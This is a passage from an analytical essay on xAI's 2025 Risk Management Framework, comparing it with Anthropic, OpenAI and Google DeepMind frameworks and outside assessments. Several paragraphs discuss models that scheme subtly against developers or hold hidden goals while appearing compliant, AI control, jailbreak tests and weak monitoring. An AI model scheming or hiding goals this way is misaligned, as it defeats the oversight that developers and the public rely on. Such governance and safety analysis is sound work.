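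More evidence emerged in February 2026, when two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Ba thanked Musk on leaving and did not publicly complain about safety, but former employees complained about it anonymously to The Verge. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one of them calling safety a "dead org at xAI". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

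Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to make the company faster. He answered the criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's news page. This answer fits poorly with the RMF, in which xAI said it makes particular people responsible for particular risks.

The most detailed allegations come from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leading position. In June 2026, shortly after becoming president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety would lead it to break the law, for instance by helping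 to spread weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safeguards he proposed and fired him in September 2025, just before he was to brief company leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

If Kim is right, xAI fired a senior employee for raising safety concerns in the same month that Stein-Perlman questioned its will to deal with them. The firing also came only weeks after xAI promised in the RMF to protect employees from retaliation if they reported breaches of the framework. But these are one party's claims in a lawsuit, and they don't entirely agree with what other former employees said. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him, whereas the former employee quoted by The Decoder blamed Musk.

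"Zero safety" is an exaggeration in any case. xAI published the alignment audit of Grok 4.20 in April 2026, two months after the departures, and someone must have built and run the jailbreak tests for Grok 4.6. xAI evidently had people who could do more than it had shown in August 2025. The cards don't list how many there were, and most of the work in the latest one is measuring the model's knowledge and refusals, the kind of safety work Stein-Perlman considered less important.

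## How the framework compared with others and how people judged it

Stein-Perlman acknowledged that other developers had the same faults to some extent, which makes his criticisms of xAI count for somewhat less. But when he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each committed to more in their frameworks than xAI had in the RMF.

### The rival frameworks in September 2025

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Much of the table below comes from passages they quote, and most of the rest comes from METR's survey and Stein-Perlman. Except where marked, the Google DeepMind column describes version 2.0 of its framework, which the company replaced on 22 September.

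| | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | None, only two limits on behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction; automated AI research | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; automated AI research |
| After a model crosses one | No set procedure | Stronger safeguards and security | No release without safeguards; at the top level, safeguards during development too | Recommended security levels; a written safety case |
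| Misalignment | Honesty test, training and system prompts | A written safety case once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Safeguards against a misaligned model, with an unclear trigger | Control, in outline |
| Security | Claims to stop non-state thieves | Claims to stop most criminals, but not many insiders | Claims to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Claims the second of five levels on a scale by the research institute RAND |
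| Who decides | Unnamed "risk owners" | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, with a safety group advising; a board committee can overrule | Names three internal councils |
| Outside review | May show unredacted reports to vetted red teams or agencies | A roughly yearly check that it follows its own procedures | Security audits; outside tests of safeguards if it sees a need | No firm commitment (version 3.0) |

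xAI's framework differs most from the others in what follows a worrying test result. Anthropic, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model was well short of that threshold, or if Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place and assessed the model again. xAI tested for similar knowledge but named no score that would oblige it to act.

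The rivals also covered AI that speeds up AI research, while xAI had only offered to report on its own use of AI. One OpenAI threshold was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind gave the example of doubling the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024.

None of the three companies had made very binding commitments. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could also lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had a similar clause, and its leaders could make decisions without their safety advisers. Still, a reader could tell from these documents roughly what each company was supposed to do, and notice if it did something else.

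### What Stein-Perlman thought of the rivals

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman wrote that the three companies were doing "a much better job" than xAI at testing for dangerous capabilities. He said they used better tests, probably ran them better, and tried to measure whether models could automate AI research or scheme against their developers. Sometimes they also involved outsiders more and explained their results better. He also thought they had plans for detecting and responding to misuse, which xAI seemed to lack.

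He was much less impressed by their claims about safeguards. By August 2025 all four companies said that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that safeguards and security kept the risk down. When Stein-Perlman compared the evidence at about the time of his xAI post, he found that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their misuse safeguards were hard to defeat, though not a full argument for safety. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards. It had not even specified that it used classifiers (automated filters) to block dangerous answers.

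Stein-Perlman thought no company was doing enough on security. He considered the third RAND level appropriate for models of the time, because criminals might steal one and spread it. Anthropic said it could resist organised cybercrime groups, which would be adequate if true. But its standard excluded insiders who have access, or can request access, to systems that process model weights. Until May 2025, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic widened the exclusion a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, a model that had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic could not have met the old version. He objected to the exclusion because outsiders can often get in through an insider, which was also why he doubted xAI's claim.

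OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop, and Stein-Perlman guessed that its security was slightly above the second level. Google DeepMind did not justify its claim to have reached the second level, but he believed it, though he thought that level was too low. So xAI was not the only company to make a poorly supported claim about security, but its claim was harder to believe than the others.

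Stein-Perlman also thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not worked out enough of their plans for misalignment. Anthropic had mostly promised to write a safety case later. OpenAI listed options for showing that a misaligned model was safe, but he considered some of them confused. Google DeepMind planned to use control, which means measures that should prevent harm even if the model is misaligned. He thought this plan was good in the abstract but not credible without more detail. He thought xAI's plan was about the wrong thing, because it measured lying and flattery in certain situations and did not address models that scheme subtly.

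### What the systematic comparisons found

Stelling and colleagues scored the August 2025 RMF. They gave each framework up to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted the criteria by importance. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and others checked it for consistency. The team marked frameworks down for phrases such as "we may consider" and ignored anything a company had promised or done outside its framework.

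xAI scored 16%, which put it joint eighth of twelve with the chipmaker NVIDIA. That is close to the median of 18%, and not far behind Google DeepMind. Nobody did well by this standard, which is deliberately demanding for such a young field.

| Part of the assessment | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
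| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 16% | 49% | 35% | 11% | 20% |
| Overall | 16% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |

xAI did better in some places than Stein-Perlman's verdict would suggest. Stelling and colleagues considered its five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the leading example of a published risk model in any framework. They also credited it for putting numbers on the harm from misuse that it wanted to prevent, though it set no such level for loss of control. It scored 75% for protecting employees who report breaches, against 10% or less for most companies.

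But xAI's score for treating risks, the part that covers most of Stein-Perlman's complaints, was the lowest of the twelve. xAI got 0% for its security measures, because it described none, and 0% for its measures against loss of control, where the median was only 6%. Stelling and colleagues liked the clarity of the MASK criterion but could not see how the score indicated the level of risk. They reached much the same conclusion as Stein-Perlman on this point, though in a different way.

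Their method could not test his main objection directly, because they scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment would work. A company can get credit for a threshold that is far too lax. Some of the scores also look generous to xAI. It got 50% on commitments to stop when safeguards fall short, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, partly because its two criteria for release could count as such a policy. Yet xAI had said only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, and had left itself an exception for releases with large benefits. In an appendix, they also praise xAI for planning separate risk owners for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but that passage came from the February draft and xAI had since removed it.

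Rankings also depend on what the assessors measure. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but Stein-Perlman's scorecard, which also counted what companies did in practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's December 2025 survey, lists nine elements that frameworks tend to share and records which companies include them. It covers xAI's August RMF, which xAI did not replace until the end of December. xAI had six of the nine elements. It lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and a schedule for tests. Eight of the other eleven companies had more than six, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine.

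Even six is a little generous. METR counted xAI as having capability thresholds and quoted as evidence a sentence near the start of xAI's RMF that mentions "quantitative thresholds" the company "may utilize". The two thresholds xAI actually set are for lying and for answering dangerous questions, not for capabilities.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes a broader index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

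This result is only loosely about the framework, because the reviewers also considered research, reporting and other public information. They probably worked from xAI's framework of December 2025, since xAI's rewrite took effect on 30 June, only about a week before the index came out. xAI was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, and all three companies with failing grades were among those four. xAI's grade may be low partly because it did not respond. The panel included several people known for their worries about advanced AI, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, so its standards were probably close to Stein-Perlman's.

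### How readers responded

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Stein-Perlman but stressed a different weakness. In a passage that AI Lab Watch quotes, he complained that xAI listed no procedure, veto points, thresholds or rules for deciding whether to release a model. He paraphrased xAI as saying "we may do various things depending on the situation".

He either overlooked the two numerical criteria or did not think they deserved to be called thresholds, but his complaint otherwise holds up well. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 10% for how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. This was the joint lowest score, and nine of the twelve companies got at least 50%. The weakness matters because of the exception for beneficial releases. If nobody in particular has to weigh the benefits against the risks, or write down the result, it is hard to say what the exception excludes.

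The discussion under the LessWrong post was short and mostly about whether MASK is realistic. Besides the commenter who mocked the zoo scene, one participant suggested that a model might take "assistant" in the prompt to mean an AI assistant, but agreed that the model would suspect a test. Another reply granted that the test might not measure honesty properly, but argued that this was a smaller problem than the weak connection between lying under pressure and misalignment. That seems right, since making the zoo scene more realistic would not address Stein-Perlman's main objection.

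Another reader asked whether companies that run Grok internally could solve the problem by writing their own system prompts. A company could probably make Grok lie less this way, as xAI did with its honesty instruction. But a model with hidden goals might follow the instruction only as long as doing so served those goals.

xAI does not appear to have answered the post. The lack of disagreement that Stein-Perlman noted after a week is weak evidence that he was right, because LessWrong's readers are more worried about AI takeover than most people and few of them had reason to defend xAI.

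### Whether safety frameworks matter at all

The most serious challenge to Stein-Perlman's approach came before the final RMF existed. In July 2025 he criticised xAI's safety record in a short note on LessWrong, pointing out among other things that the company's promised update was late. A commenter replied that the key question was what xAI was asking governments to do, and that the quality of a company's framework was the wrong thing to look at.

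The commenter started from the premise that nothing any current AI company might plausibly do would make it safe to build AI much smarter than people. If so, differences between companies' safeguards hardly affect the outcome. A company can still affect whether anyone builds such AI in the near future by supporting serious regulation, speaking openly about the danger of catastrophe, or using its AI to help people coordinate on holding back.

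By these standards, xAI did not look obviously worse than its rivals. The commenter thought that Musk had historically been more outspoken about catastrophic risk than any other leader of a major AI company, and that putting Grok on X could help public discussion. But the commenter also thought that making Grok flatter Musk was bad for trust, and that Musk seemed to have become less keen on regulation.

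The commenter thought frameworks had some use, since they can help make risks widely known, but that none of them really committed a company to stop if the risks became too high. In the commenter's view, many served as "safety washing" that gave readers the false impression that companies had the danger under control, so a company that wrote less of this might even be doing some good.

Stein-Perlman shared some of the pessimism about frameworks and tests but disagreed about the premise. He thought that most of a company's effect on the risk of catastrophe came from how well it prepared for dangerous models, not from its influence on regulation. He also valued frameworks as evidence of how a company thinks. A company that plans to check how hard its safeguards are to break shows that it has understood the problem, while one that only plans to lower its score on a test of dangerous knowledge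 does not.

This is a good reply, and it holds even if frameworks don't restrain companies. Stein-Perlman's complaint about the RMF is largely that it shows xAI misunderstanding misalignment, and a non-binding document can show that. But the reply does not answer the commenter's premise that no company could make such AI safe, in which case xAI's misunderstanding would make little difference. The commenter allowed that control might be an exception, and control is one of the methods Stein-Perlman recommended.

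The commenter's measure is hard to apply because the commenter admitted not knowing what xAI was lobbying for, and a company can support regulation in public while resisting it in private. The commenter also thought that companies should keep even their not very important promises, and counted the late update against xAI. By that standard, releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which failed xAI's own criterion, was worse than the late update.

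A related exchange that July concerned Grok's willingness to help with dangerous requests. One participant argued that ignoring "safety theater" is not negligence, because refusals do nothing about the risk of AI taking over. This defence of xAI became harder to make after August, when the company said it relied on safeguards to prevent Grok 4 from helping to make biological and chemical weapons, because any failure of those safeguards would then be a failure by xAI's own standard.

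Later events support much of the scepticism about frameworks. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published three weeks after the xAI post, dropped the names of the three councils and the example of a doubled pace of AI research. It also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough, though it explained its reasons at length. By July, according to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger levels.

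Stein-Perlman had half expected this. In August 2025 he wrote that companies would probably abandon their plans for strong security because of the cost, and that their policies openly allowed them to do so. The retreat makes the rivals' frameworks look less like a standard that xAI failed to reach. But people could identify the retreat because the rivals' earlier promises had been specific, and xAI had committed to much less.

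The methods he preferred to benchmarks have also had mixed results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and sets out how outside experts should review them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess in October was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

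So even Anthropic, whose approach Stein-Perlman had presented as better than xAI's, still relied mostly on its models being unable to do enough harm. He had said in 2025 that this argument was the one available for now and that developers would need others later. A year later, Anthropic had not made those other arguments convincing. It had, however, given METR examples that it withheld from the public version. These led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, and METR was able to say so publicly. xAI had released Grok 4.6 two months earlier with no alignment audit in its model card.
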